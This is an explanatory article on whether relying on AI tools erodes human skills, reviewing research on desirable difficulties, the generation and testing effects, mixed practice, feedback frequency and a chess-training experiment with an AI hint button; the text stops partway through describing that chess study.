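# Does using AI erode skills? What research on effortful learning shows

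## Performance during practice and skill that lasts

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT write essays, solve mathematics problems and produce working code, so people can finish these tasks without doing the mental work they used to require. Do people who use AI this way still learn the skill, and do those who already had it keep it? Commentators often call both concerns "deskilling", the general term for workers having less skill after a technology takes over part of their work.

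Since the nineteenth century, psychologists have studied how the conditions of practice affect later memory and skill. Researchers who test people after a period of AI use borrow many ideas from that work, above all the distinction between how well someone does during practice and what they can still do afterwards.

### Performance and learning

*Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015), a review of research on movement skills and verbal memory, defines learning as the relatively permanent changes in knowledge or behaviour that support long-term retention and transfer. Transfer means using a skill in situations that differ from those of practice. Performance is what a teacher or researcher can observe during practice or straight after it, with whatever help is present.

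Learning can happen with no visible change in performance. In 1930 Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. Some rats found food at the end from the first day. Others found none until day 11, and until then they made as many errors as rats that never got any. When the food appeared, their errors immediately fell to about the level of the rats that had always had it, so they must have been learning the maze all along.

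The opposite case, good performance with little learning, matters more for AI. Rohrer and Taylor (2007) taught people to calculate the volumes of four kinds of solid. One group practised one kind at a time, and the other practised all four in mixed order. The first group solved more problems during practice. A week later, it solved 20 percent of new problems and the mixed-order group solved 63 percent, according to Bjork and Bjork (2011) in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*. Baddeley and Longman (1978) found a milder version of this effect in British postal workers learning to type postcodes. Workers who practised for several hours a day reached any given standard in fewer days, but those who spread their practice out retained the skill better.

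The postal workers with spread-out practice were also less satisfied with their training. They felt they were falling behind the others, and during training they were. People seem to misjudge which kind of practice works better even after being tested on what they learned. Kornell and Bjork (2008) had participants learn the styles of 12 painters from sample paintings, either grouped by painter or mixed together. Mixing helped participants identify the painters of new works, yet most said after the test that grouping had helped more. Soderstrom and Bjork conclude that learners commonly mistake their current performance for a sign of long-term learning.

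AI adds another complication, because practice scores then reflect the combined performance of the person and the tool. A student who hands in ten correct answers from a chatbot has performed well, but a teacher who sees only the answers cannot tell whether the student could solve another problem alone.

### Storage strength and retrieval strength

In 1992, Robert and Elizabeth Bjork, psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed an explanation for these results. They assume that every item in memory has two separate strengths. *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice* (Bjork and Bjork, 2020) defines storage strength as how well a person has learned the item, which depends on how closely it connects with related items in memory. Retrieval strength is how easily the person can recall it now, given the cues at hand. A hotel guest's room number has high retrieval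 strength during the stay but low storage strength, so the guest cannot recall it a month later. The telephone number of a childhood home may be well learned but hard to recall now.

On this account, performance at any moment depends only on retrieval strength. Storage strength slows the loss of retrieval strength and speeds its recovery when the person studies or practises again. The Bjorks also assume that storage strength is never lost. If so, forgetting is a loss of access to what was learned, and someone who has let a skill lapse should relearn it faster than a beginner would learn it.

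People gain less storage strength from studying or recalling an item when its retrieval strength is already high. Rereading a definition right away adds little because it is still fresh, while returning to it after three days, when recalling it takes some effort, adds more. This is why spacing out practice, which lets people forget a little between sessions, can slow them down at first but leave them with more in the end. The same reasoning suggests that people will learn little from an answer in full view on a screen. In their 2011 chapter, the Bjorks warn that learners who look up something they could have produced themselves lose "a powerful learning opportunity".

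Researchers cannot observe storage strength directly, so they infer it from how slowly people forget and how quickly they relearn. The account is therefore an interpretation of the experiments and not separate evidence for their findings.

### Desirable difficulties

Robert Bjork introduced the term "desirable difficulty" in 1994 for conditions that make practice harder or slower but improve later performance. The examples in the 2011 chapter are spacing study sessions, mixing topics, varying the conditions of practice and using tests to study. Two related findings are well known. People remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they read it (the generation effect), and they remember it better in the long term after recalling it than after studying it again (the testing effect).

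Kerr and Booth (1978) had children practise throwing beanbags at a target on the floor. One group practised only from 3 feet, and the other from 2 and 4 feet. On a later test from 3 feet, the second group was more accurate, even though it had never practised from that distance.

These difficulties are desirable only if the learner has the background to respond to them, because they help by triggering the mental processes that support understanding and remembering. Bjork and Bjork say that the learner must eventually be able to meet or overcome the challenge, though a failed attempt can still have some value if it brings relevant knowledge to mind and so prepares the learner for the explanation that follows. The right level of difficulty therefore depends on what the person already knows. A hint from an AI system may help a beginner who is stuck but deprive a more advanced student of useful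 practice. Some beginners may even do better to start with a worked example, a problem shown with its full solution, than to attempt the problem themselves.

If a difficulty counts as desirable whenever learning improves, the term "desirable difficulty" is circular and explains nothing. Hodges and Lohse, writing about movement skills, ask researchers to identify desirable difficulties in advance. They suggest that such a difficulty should be relevant to the task, new to the learner and solvable for them. These criteria help, but a teacher or software designer still has to judge what a particular person can solve.

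### From passive to interactive study

Effort is hard to see, since a student reading a book may be thinking hard or barely thinking. In *The ICAP Framework*, Chi and Wylie (2014) therefore classify what learners visibly do as interactive, constructive, active or passive. They predict that people learn most in the interactive mode and least in the passive one.

| Mode | What the learner does | Example with a text | What the learner should then manage |
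|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Receives the material | Reads it through | Recall it in the same context |
| Active | Handles or selects parts of it | Underlines key sentences | Apply it to similar problems |
| Constructive | Produces ideas that go beyond it | Explains it in their own words | Transfer it to unfamiliar problems |
| Interactive | Develops ideas in dialogue | Asks and answers questions with a partner | Create new ideas with the partner |

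In this scheme, passive learners pay attention to the material but do nothing else with it that an observer could see. They read, watch or receive it without having to produce, recall or decide anything. Daydreaming is too disengaged to be on the scale. Chi and Wylie suppose that passive learners tend to store new information separately from what they already believe. They cite a student who had read about blood clotting and could recite that platelets form a scab over a cut. But when an interviewer asked for her own theory of how cuts heal, she said that the cut vessel dies and the heart stops sending blood to it.

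The most direct support for the ranking comes from an experiment in Chi's laboratory. Menekse and colleagues (2013) had materials science students read a text, read and highlight it, interpret a graph of the same information by themselves, or interpret the graph with a partner. Learning rose by about 8 to 10 percent with each step up the ranking. But students in the two higher conditions never saw the text, so the difference between highlighting and interpreting could reflect the change in material as well as the change in activity. Much of the remaining evidence comes from other researchers' experiments, which Chi and Wylie sorted into their categories after the results were known. They also acknowledge that a silent listener may be thinking hard, so the ranking describes what is likely and can't show how much a particular person is learning.

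Chi and Wylie wrote before the current chatbots existed, but they allowed that a computer could be a partner in dialogue if its responses are relevant to the content. They classify the exchange by what the learner does, so picking an option from a menu counts only as active, however responsive the software is. By the same standard, a student who reads a chatbot's finished essay is in the passive mode, while one who argues with the chatbot over several turns, adding their own ideas, may be in the interactive mode.

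### Offloading, failure to acquire and skill decay

Handing mental work to a chatbot is a recent form of cognitive offloading, which people do all the time. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define the term as using physical action to change what a task requires the mind to process, in order to reduce mental demand. Their examples are tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. In research on AI, the term covers any shift of mental work to an external aid, which may now do the entire task.

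Offloading does not in itself harm skill. A calculator in a physics lesson saves the student some arithmetic and leaves more time for physics, but in an arithmetic lesson it removes the practice. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Designing Against Deskilling*. A learner who asks an AI assistant how to approach a problem can still practise solving it, while one who delegates the problem by asking for the complete answer gives up most of the practice.

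Delegation could reduce skill in two ways. The first is failure to acquire, in which the practice that would have built the skill never takes place. For example, someone who moves to a new city and follows satellite navigation on every drive may live there for years without learning the streets. The second is skill decay, the loss of an ability through lack of use. Someone who did long division fluently at school and has used a calculator ever since may find, twenty years later, that they have forgotten the steps.

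Terms vary between fields. In medicine, Berzin and Topol's *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* reserves "deskilling" for the erosion of an ability that a clinician already has and uses "never-skilling" for the failure to acquire one. Berzin and Topol add that an experienced clinician may know little about a particular rare presentation, and so can be an expert in some cases and a beginner in others on the same day. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, also treat the two as separate possibilities and suggest that people may not notice either one. Their paper is theoretical and gives reasons to expect such effects, but it doesn't measure them.

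Evidence that AI keeps people from acquiring a skill does not establish that it erodes skills they already have, or vice versa. Researchers can test for failure to acquire a skill by giving beginners practice with or without AI and seeing who ends up more skilled. Testing for decay requires people who already had the skill, and some record of how good they were before they started using AI.

### What a study needs, and how to read its numbers

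A study of either question needs a comparison group, because people improve with practice and get worse without it whether or not they use AI. Random assignment makes the comparison much stronger. If students choose whether to use AI, the weaker ones may use it more often, and their poor results later may be due to their being weaker from the start.

It also needs an unaided test, taken without AI or other help. Many studies fail on this point. Deng and colleagues did a meta-analysis of ChatGPT and student performance, statistically pooling the results of earlier studies. *The Wrong Test* (2026), a blog post about how educators measure learning, reports that only nine of the 51 studies behind their performance estimate clearly prohibited ChatGPT during the assessment. Nine allowed it and 33 did not report either way. Higher scores in the other 42 may show only that ChatGPT writes good answers.

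It is also better to test after a delay. Bloom and Shuell (1981) had high school students learn French vocabulary either in one 30-minute session or for 10 minutes on each of three days. The groups did equally well on a test straight after the last session, but seven days later the students who had spread out their study remembered more.

Researchers often report the difference between two groups as an effect size, written d or g. The effect size d is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If one group averages 70 points, the other averages 65 and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 0.5. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the average member of the better group would outscore about 69 percent of the other group. The statistic g is d with a small correction for small samples.

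When each answer is either right or wrong, researchers often use odds. A 60 percent chance of a correct answer means 60 right for every 40 wrong, or odds of 1.5. An odds ratio of 0.75 multiplies those odds by 0.75, which gives 1.125, or a chance of about 53 percent. A 25 percent cut in the odds therefore lowers the chance by about 7 percentage points. If the starting chance were 90 percent, the same ratio would lower it only to about 87 percent.

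*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten years of records from the online mathematics platform ALEKS. According to a summary by the think tank FutureEd, the share of word problems answered correctly fell to about 60 percent after ChatGPT's release, a reduction of roughly 25 percent in the odds of a correct answer. That implies a share of about 67 percent before the release.

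Maier and colleagues had adults practise fractions, some with an AI assistant and some without, and then tested everyone unaided. During practice the AI group got 77 percent right and the group without AI 68 percent, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. On the unaided test the AI group scored 62 percent and the other group 65 percent, a difference of about 0.09 standard deviations in the opposite direction. Maier and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.80 for the test, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.42 to 1.51. If a person had a 65 percent chance of answering correctly after practising without AI, that interval would put their chance after practising with AI between about 44 and 74 percent. The result is therefore not good evidence that the assistant harmed learning, but it is compatible with a substantial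 harm or a modest benefit. Fewer than 40 percent of the AI group ever asked for a complete answer, and all participants took the test in the same session as the practice, before they had much time to forget.

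## Generating and recalling words instead of reading them

Much of the evidence that effort helps learning comes from experiments on the generation effect (producing words instead of reading them) and the testing effect (recalling material instead of studying it again). These experiments compare producing an answer with receiving one, and people face the same choice when AI can supply the answer.

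### The first generation experiments

Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, looked for solid evidence for the common belief in learning by doing and found only scattered studies with conflicting results. In some of these, experimenters compared participants' memory for words they had come up with themselves with other people's memory for words from a fixed list. That comparison is unfair because people may choose words they find easy to remember.

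Slamecka and Graf, psychologists at the University of Toronto, therefore made the answers predictable. They gave people in the generating condition a rule, a cue word and the first letter of the answer. Under the synonym rule, for example, a person who saw *rapid* and *f* would say *fast*. People in the reading condition saw *rapid* and *fast* together. Everyone said both words aloud, so both groups spoke the same words. The task was easy, with a typical error rate of 6 percent in the first experiment, and the researchers left wrong answers out of the scoring.

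That experiment had 24 students and 100 word pairs, 20 for each of five rules: the answer was an associate of the cue (*lamp–light*), a member of the same category (*ruby–diamond*), its opposite, a synonym or a rhyme. Straight after the cards, the students picked each answer out of a set of three words. Those who had generated the answers recognised more of them than those who had read them, and were more confident about the ones they got right. The size of the advantage did not differ reliably between the rules, and it made no difference whether students had four seconds per card or went at their own pace.

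In another experiment, each of 12 students generated half of the words and read the other half, and only some of them knew that a test was coming. They recognised more of the words they had generated, whether or not they had expected the test, so the effect does not seem to depend on trying to memorise the words.

Slamecka and Graf used 66 rhyming pairs to test whether people who have to produce an answer simply pay more attention to everything on the card. Students were better at recognising answers they had generated, but no better at recognising the cues, even though they had to read each cue to find a rhyme for it. The result was less clear when the researchers tested recall with the same pairs. Over five rounds of study and testing, students who saw the cue recalled 68 percent of the answers they had generated and 61 percent of those they had read. Students who saw the answer recalled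 53 percent of the cues when they had generated the answer and 51 percent when they had read it. The advantage of generating looks larger for answers than for cues, but that difference could be due to chance.

The remaining experiment used free recall, in which people write down what they remember without cues. Twelve students went through a list of 60 pairs five times, with a recall test after each pass. They remembered more of the words they had generated than the words they had read, though the gap narrowed over the last two rounds as they learned the list. The experiments were small and the tests came only moments after study, so they showed that the effect exists but not how long it lasts.

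### The size of the generation effect and its limits

Psychologists have since repeated the experiment hundreds of times. A meta-analysis of 86 studies, published by Bertsch and colleagues in 2007, found an average advantage of 0.40 standard deviations. *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint* (McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2020) pooled 310 experiments from 126 articles. On average, people remembered 48 percent of what they had read and 58 percent of what they had generated.

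That estimate is probably a little high. Experiments with eight people per condition found an advantage of about 14 points on average, and those with 120 found about 8. This can happen when small studies are published mainly if their results are striking. After correcting for this, McCurdy and colleagues still estimate an advantage of 8 points.

The effect does not appear to fade quickly. Most of the experiments tested memory immediately, but in the minority that waited more than a day, the advantage was about 16 points, compared with 10 on immediate tests. The two figures come from different experiments, so other differences between those experiments may explain part of the gap.

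People remember a word better when they produce it than when they read it, but on average they gain nothing further when it is hard to produce. McCurdy and colleagues pooled the experiments that had included an easy and a hard version of the task, and found that the advantage over reading was 18 points for the easy version and 17 for the hard one. In 1979, however, Tyler and colleagues had found that people recalled the answers to hard anagrams better than the answers to easy ones, as we would expect if generating words helps because it takes more mental effort than reading them. The pooled result is a problem for the idea that any extra difficulty is good for learning, although the "hard" tasks in these experiments were only puzzles about single words.

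The experiments themselves may also exaggerate the effect. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) concluded from a series of experiments that the effect is inflated when the same person generates some words and reads others. This happens partly because people concentrate on the generated words and neglect the rest, and partly because recalling some words can interfere with recalling others. In the pooled results, the advantage was 14 points when the same people did both tasks and 7 points when separate groups did them, which is consistent with their conclusion. The smaller figure is more relevant to questions about AI, since someone who reads finished answers all day has no self-produced answers competing for their attention.

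The effect vanishes when the material has no meaning. McElroy and Slamecka (1982) had people complete rhymes that were real words, such as *sand–band*, or invented ones, such as *sand–dand*. Generating improved memory only for the real words. In the pooled data, the advantage was 13 points for words, 21 for numbers and less than half a point for nonwords. A likely reason is that producing a real word activates what a person already knows about it, which gives them more ways to recall it later, while they have no such knowledge of *dand*. Generating can still help with nonwords that have been given a meaning, as it did in one of the experiments in *A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition*, where people learned made-up terms as the names of ordinary things.

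Hirshman and Bjork argued that at least two mechanisms were needed to explain how the size of the effect varied with the kind of recall test. They proposed that generating a word strengthens memory for both the word and its connection with the cue. Later versions of the theory add connections between the words on a list. Each kind of test relies on these to a different degree. Recognising a word depends mostly on memory for the word, while recalling it from a cue depends on its connection with the cue. McCurdy and colleagues found an advantage for generated words on all the usual tests, of 14 points for recognition, 13 for recall with a cue and 10 for free recall. These results fit the theory but do not rule out every alternative.

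People who generate a word may also remember less about how it looked. They were better than readers at remembering where they had encountered a word or whether they had produced it themselves, but about 5 points worse at remembering visual details such as the colour of the print. Generating a word directs more attention to its meaning and less to the page than reading does.

McCurdy and colleagues also compared tasks that gave people more or less freedom. People given only a cue word later remembered 64 percent of their answers, compared with 59 percent for those also given a rule and 53 percent for those given the rule and some of the letters. Other differences between the experiments may explain part of this gap, but the results suggest that people remember an answer less well when they fill in the end of a nearly complete one than when they start with little.

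### Recalling a passage instead of rereading it

Karpicke and Zaromb (2010) observe that the testing effect resembles the generation effect on the surface. In both cases, people bring something to mind instead of looking at it. But in a generation task, people get from *rapid* to *fast* using vocabulary they have had since childhood, while to recall a passage they have to remember something they studied a few minutes or days ago. Recalling a passage is much closer to ordinary learning, and the best-known experiments on it used the kind of text that students read.

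Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, gave 120 undergraduates two passages of about 250 to 275 words, one about the sun and one about sea otters. Students read each passage for seven minutes, then spent seven more minutes on it. They reread one passage, and for the other they wrote down everything they could remember, with only the title in front of them.

Students who reread a passage had the advantage of seeing all of it again, whereas those who recalled it produced only about 70 percent of its ideas and never found out what they had missed. A different group of students took the final recall test at each delay, which was five minutes, two days or a week.

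| Time of the final test | Ideas remembered after rereading | Ideas remembered after recalling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
| 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| 1 week | 42% | 56% |

Rereading was 6 points ahead of recall after five minutes but 14 points behind after two days. The advantage of recall was 0.95 standard deviations after two days and 0.83 after a week, which is large for a change that took no extra time. Students remembered slightly more of a passage they had recalled a week earlier than of one they had reread two days earlier.

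Because of this reversal, an AI experiment with no delayed test, such as Maier and colleagues', could miss a lasting difference or even get its direction wrong.

In a second experiment, 180 students worked on one passage over four periods. One group studied it in all four. Another studied it three times and then recalled it once, and a third studied it once and recalled it three times. At the end of the session, the students rated from 1 to 7 how well they expected to remember the passage in a week.

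| Practice | Average number of readings | Expected memory (1–7) | Remembered after 5 minutes | Remembered after 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four study periods | 14.2 | 4.8 | 83% | 40% |
| Three study periods, one recall | 10.3 | 4.2 | 78% | 56% |
| One study period, three recalls | 3.4 | 4.0 | 71% | 61% |

The students who only studied read the passage about 14 times and forgot roughly half of what they had known at five minutes. Those who recalled it three times read it only three or four times and forgot about a seventh. Most of the benefit came from the first attempt at recall, since the difference between recalling the passage once (56 percent) and three times (61 percent) was not statistically significant.

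This experiment is weaker evidence than the first that recall itself helps memory. A study period lasted five minutes and a recall period ten, so the students who recalled the passage three times spent 35 minutes on it, while those who only studied spent 20. The extra time may have contributed to the recall group's better memory. In the first experiment, both activities took seven minutes.

### How dependable the testing effect is

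*The Effect of Testing Versus Restudy on Retention* (Rowland, 2014) combined 159 results from experiments that gave people the same amount of time for recall as for further study. Recall beat restudy by an average of half a standard deviation (g = 0.50, 95 percent confidence interval 0.42 to 0.58). About four in five results favoured recall, and nearly all the rest favoured restudy. The advantage of recall was 0.69 when the final test came at least a day later and 0.41 when it came sooner. Rowland left out classroom studies because researchers have less control over what students do in them.

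Recalling material helps more than rereading it only if people remember enough of it or find out the answer afterwards. When people got no feedback and recalled half the material or less on their first attempt, the average advantage over rereading was 0.03, which is practically nothing. It rose to 0.29 when they recalled between 51 and 75 percent, and to 0.56 when they recalled more. In experiments with feedback, the average advantage was 0.73.

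Kornell and colleagues (2011) proposed a bifurcation model that may explain why rereading works better at first and recall works better later. Rowland considers it a workable account of the evidence. Suppose that a passage contains 30 ideas and a student manages to recall 21 of them. Those 21 become much stronger in memory, and the other nine gain nothing. A student who rereads the passage strengthens all 30 a little. Five minutes later, that is enough for the rereader to remember most of the 30, which is more than the other student remembers. After a week, the rereader can no longer remember many of them, while the student who practiced recall still remembers most of the 21. Feedback gives that student another chance to learn the nine missed ideas, so recall has an advantage sooner.

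It is less certain why recalling an idea strengthens memory of it. Practice at recalling may not fully explain why people do better on a later recall test. If it did, the benefit should be larger when the practice and the final test have the same format, but Rowland found no sign of this. The average benefit was 0.46 when the formats matched and 0.58 when they differed, a gap that could be due to chance.

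The evidence gives more support to the view that effortful recall matters. In experiments where people had either got feedback or remembered more than three quarters of the material, those who practised by recalling gained 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations. Those who only had to recognise the right answer, for instance in a multiple-choice test, gained 0.36. In the generation experiments, by contrast, harder tasks brought no extra benefit. The two findings may be compatible, because recalling and recognising are different mental activities and may not simply be harder and easier versions of the same one. The search through memory may produce the benefit, and effort may only be a common sign of that search.

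Unlike the generation effect, the testing effect was larger when separate groups were compared (0.69) than when the same people recalled some material and only read the rest (0.43). It is therefore unlikely to result from people neglecting what they only read. Selective publication is a more serious worry, because published experiments found an average advantage of 0.58 and unpublished ones only 0.25. But the unpublished experiments more often lacked feedback and had poor initial recall. Among experiments with feedback or good initial recall, the average advantage was 0.66 in published experiments and 0.60 in unpublished ones.

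### The dispute over complex material

Most of these experiments used word lists, word pairs or short texts. In 2015, educational psychologists who study worked examples argued that the testing effect shrinks, and may disappear, as material becomes more complex. By complex material they meant material whose parts a learner has to consider together, such as an explanation of how a car's hydraulic brakes work. Even a long vocabulary list is simple in this sense, because people can learn each word separately.

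Kühn reported in 1914 that reciting material from memory helped most with nonsense syllables, less with series of words and least with verse. Gates found in 1917 that it helped more with nonsense syllables than with short biographies. One explanation is that trying to recall a jumble of items makes people organise them, which helps them later. A well-written text is already organised, so readers get this benefit without having to recall it.

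De Jonge and colleagues (2015) tested the idea with a text of 60 sentences about black holes. After 15 minutes of study, students either kept studying or filled in gaps in the sentences. Filling in the gaps gave them no advantage, even a week later. But when the researchers scrambled the order of the sentences, which destroyed the connections between them, the students who had filled in gaps forgot more slowly than those who had kept studying.

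Tran and colleagues (2015) had people learn a set of statements from which they could draw conclusions. Recall practice improved memory for the statements in one of the four experiments, but it did not make people better at drawing the conclusions in any of them. If that result holds more widely, it is a serious limit on recall practice, because much of a doctor's or an engineer's work consists of combining facts, not just remembering them.

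Critics replied the same year that nobody had defined this kind of complexity in a measurable way, and that the argument left out several experiments in which recall helped with complex material. They added that the experiments with worked examples had not varied complexity, so their results could have had other causes. Rowland's figures give the critics some support, since the average advantage of recall was about as large for prose (0.58) as for word pairs (0.59). But a student can remember each idea in a passage without understanding how the ideas fit together, and a recall test will not always reveal the difference. The evidence for a testing effect is strong when people have to remember what they read, but much weaker when they have to reason from it or solve a new kind of problem.

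### Why easy study feels effective

In Roediger and Karpicke's second experiment, the students who had only studied expected to remember the most, but a week later they remembered the least. Their confidence had some basis, because they would have done best on a test in the next few minutes. Like the people who preferred to study paintings grouped by painter, they seem to have mistaken high retrieval strength for lasting learning.

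Koriat and Bjork (2005) traced part of this error to the fact that people judge their learning while they can see both the question and the answer, but on the test they see only the question. A learner who sees the pair *cheese–cheddar* may feel sure of remembering it because the words obviously belong together. But someone who later sees only *cheese* could just as well think of *milk*, *cake* or *mouse*. Koriat and Bjork called this overconfidence an illusion of competence. To avoid it, learners would have to imagine not knowing an answer that is in front of them, which is hard to do.

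Trying to recall the answer removes this problem, because learners have to do what the test will require and find out what they do not know. That may be why the students who had practised recall gave lower predictions. It may also be why people avoid the method, since rereading a page is more pleasant than struggling to remember it.

The same mismatch appears in real teaching. Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) compared two ways of teaching the same content in introductory physics classes at Harvard University. In some classes, students listened to a polished lecture. In others, they worked on problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. Students scored higher on a test after the classes with group work, but felt they had learned more from the lectures. They apparently took the confusion and false starts of working on a problem as signs that they weren't learning,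 and a fluent explanation as a sign that they understood.

A chatbot's explanation is usually fluent too, and it stays on the screen while the user decides whether they have understood it. These experiments give good reason not to rely on people's impression that they learn a lot from AI, though they may be right. Surveys in which workers report that AI has damaged their skills need the same caution, because a feeling of having learned little can also be wrong.

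### From remembered passages to working skills

People who want to remember what an AI system has told them will probably retain more if they close the window, write down what they can recall and then check it than if they reread the answer. They may also benefit from attempting a question before asking it, provided they know enough to produce a sensible answer. Nearly all of the evidence for this comes from undergraduates who learned words or short texts, and the longest delay before the final test in Roediger and Karpicke's experiments was a week.

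Professional skill involves much more than remembering such material. A programmer has to work out why a program fails, and a lawyer has to decide which of many facts matter to a case. The multiplication experiment in *A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition* tested something closer to a skill than the word lists did, and people again gained from producing the answers themselves. But unlike most professional problems, multiplication has a small set of answers that people can learn by heart.

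All these experiments also study new learning, so they are not evidence about whether people lose skills they already have. They do give a reason to expect people to fail to learn a skill when they read answers they could have worked out.

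## Help on every attempt in movement training and chess

Findings about remembering words may not carry over to skills, since a person can know how to serve a tennis ball and still hit it into the net. But experiments on movement training have also found that conditions which help people during practice can leave them worse off afterwards. One such condition is getting feedback on every attempt, which resembles practising with an AI system that is always available. A 12-week experiment with chess players has since directly tested constant access to AI help.

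### Blocked and random practice

Shea and Morgan (1979), in *Contextual Interference Effects on the Acquisition, Retention, and Transfer of a Motor Skill*, taught people three fast arm movements. Each movement involved knocking down some of six barriers in a set order as quickly as possible after a signal. Everyone made 18 attempts at each movement. The blocked group finished all its attempts at one movement before starting the next, while the random group kept switching between the three.

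The blocked group was faster during practice. Half of the participants were then tested after 10 minutes and the rest after 10 days, with the movements sometimes in blocks and sometimes in random order. On these tests, the slowest people were those who had practised in blocks and had to respond in random order. The random group also did better on movements that neither group had practised, especially the most complex one.

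The random test put the blocked group at a disadvantage because during practice they had always known which movement was coming and had never had to pick the right one quickly. This disadvantage explains less of the difference on the new movements, which were unfamiliar to everyone.

Researchers call this effect contextual interference, because switching between tasks makes each of them harder to practise. *The Effects of Contextual Interference Learning* (Ammar, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2024) describes two explanations. Shea and Zimny suggested in 1983 that people who switch between movements process each one more deeply. Lee and Magill suggested that people partly forget how to make one movement while practising the others, and have to work it out again each time. In blocked practice, people still remember their last attempt and can repeat it without much thought. This explanation fits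 the Bjorks' idea that people gain little from practising something they can already recall easily.

### A smaller effect outside the laboratory

Shea and Morgan recommended that instructors teach several skills in each session, and the advice entered textbooks. The evidence for it is much weaker in sport than in the laboratory. Brady (2004), in *Contextual Interference*, pooled 137 effect sizes and found that random practice had an average advantage of 0.38 standard deviations. Two newer meta-analyses include only tests given at least a day after practice. *High contextual interference improves retention in motor learning* (Czyż, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) covers tests of the practised skill, and *The effect of contextual interference on transfer in motor learning* (Czyż, Wójcik and Solarská, 2024) covers tests of new variations.

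| Meta-analysis | Type of test | Advantage of random practice in the laboratory | Advantage in sport and other applied settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brady | Practised skills and new variations | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Czyż and colleagues, 54 studies | Practised skills | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| Czyż and colleagues, 34 studies | New variations | 0.75 | 0.34 |

Neither of the two newer averages for applied settings differs reliably from zero. The average for practised skills is 0.23, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.62. It fell to −0.01 when Czyż and colleagues removed three extreme results, but another statistical method gave 0.35. The benefit outside the laboratory could therefore be moderate or zero.

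Ammar and colleagues looked only at sport and physical education and compared how much people improved rather than how well they did at the end. Performance rose about 25 percent with mixed practice and 22 percent with blocked practice from before training to the later test. That difference could be due to chance. Only 37 of the 183 results they pooled fit the predicted pattern.

The two research teams have since criticized each other's methods. In *Advancing Contextual Interference* (Ammar, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025), Ammar's team objects that Czyż's team included studies whose groups may have differed before training began. Czyż's team objects that Ammar's team missed studies because it left out an important group of databases. But both teams find little benefit in applied settings and consider most of the original studies poor. Many of those studies were also too small. Brady calculated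 that a typical study had only a 43 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations.

Laboratory tasks are usually simple, and people soon perform them about as well as they ever will. Mixing the tasks gives people more to work out. But a beginner learning a volleyball serve already has plenty to work out, so switching between skills may be too much. This would fit the condition that a difficulty is desirable only if the learner can cope with it.

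Age may explain part of the gap between settings. Of the 418 children and teenagers in the analysis of practised skills, 400 trained in applied settings, while all the people over 60 trained in laboratories. Random practice hardly helped the young participants and helped the oldest ones most, so the effects of age and setting are hard to separate. Among adults alone, Brady still found a smaller benefit in applied settings than in laboratories, though the gap was narrower.

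The laboratory figures are therefore a poor guide to how much adults learning a complicated job would gain from harder practice. Some may already find the work as difficult as they can manage, and AI help could remove an obstacle for them without removing useful practice.

### Feedback on every attempt

In movement research, feedback usually means telling people after an attempt how far they missed the target. Psychologists long assumed that more frequent feedback helped people learn more. In 1984, Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter pointed out that many of the supporting experiments had tested people while they were still getting feedback, and so had measured performance rather than learning.

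The guidance hypothesis holds that feedback improves people's performance while they have it, because it guides their next attempt, but that people who get it every time can come to depend on it. They have little reason to judge by feel whether a movement went well, so when the feedback stops they cannot tell what to correct. Constant feedback may also lead people to adjust for tiny errors that are only chance variation, which keeps their movements from becoming consistent.

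Winstein and Schmidt (1990) tested the hypothesis by having people learn to move a lever in a set pattern. One group got feedback after every attempt. The other got it after half the attempts, often at first and then less and less. The two groups did about equally well during practice. On a test without feedback a day later, the group that had received less feedback reproduced the pattern more accurately.

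That group got less feedback overall, but it also gradually got used to working without it, and this comparison cannot show which of the two helped. This matters for the design of AI tutors, because a tutor could help beginners freely and then reduce its help if gradual withdrawal works, but should limit its help from the start if people simply learn more with less feedback.

Frequent feedback can be better when the task is complex. Wulf, Shea and Matschiner (1998) had people practise slalom movements on a ski simulator, a platform that slides from side to side on curved rails. Some participants got feedback about the timing of their push on every attempt, and others got it on half of their attempts. Those who got it every time did better on a later test without feedback. The movement involves the whole body, and a beginner may not discover good timing alone. Feedback about timing also leaves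 the learner to work out most of the movement, so it is harder to depend on.

Wulf and Shea argued in 2002 that principles from simple movement tasks do not generalise to complex skills. Results from the ski simulator support their argument for feedback, and results from sport support it for mixed practice. The guidance hypothesis still identifies a real risk that people may stop doing for themselves what the help does for them. How much they lose depends on what the help does and whether they could have done it alone.

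### Chess training with a button for the best move

Chess players have trained with computers for decades, but they have to play other people without computer help. An unaided test therefore measures the skill that players want.

For *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning*, Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani (2025) ran a 12-week online training programme for 216 chess club members. All had trained for at least a year and about half were 18 or younger, according to Glessmer's (2026) blog post *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*. Participants received 10 dollars and could earn up to 150 dollars in bonuses. The programme was in addition to their usual sessions with a coach.

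The players practised against a chess program set to their level. *Research platform overview*, a page on Poulidis's website, describes the help they got. When a player reached an important position, an alert said there was a best move to find but did not show it. After the player moved, the system either confirmed that this was the best move or revealed the one they had missed and explained it. The researchers randomly assigned some players to a version that added a button revealing the best move at any time, along with the idea behind it and a suggested continuation.

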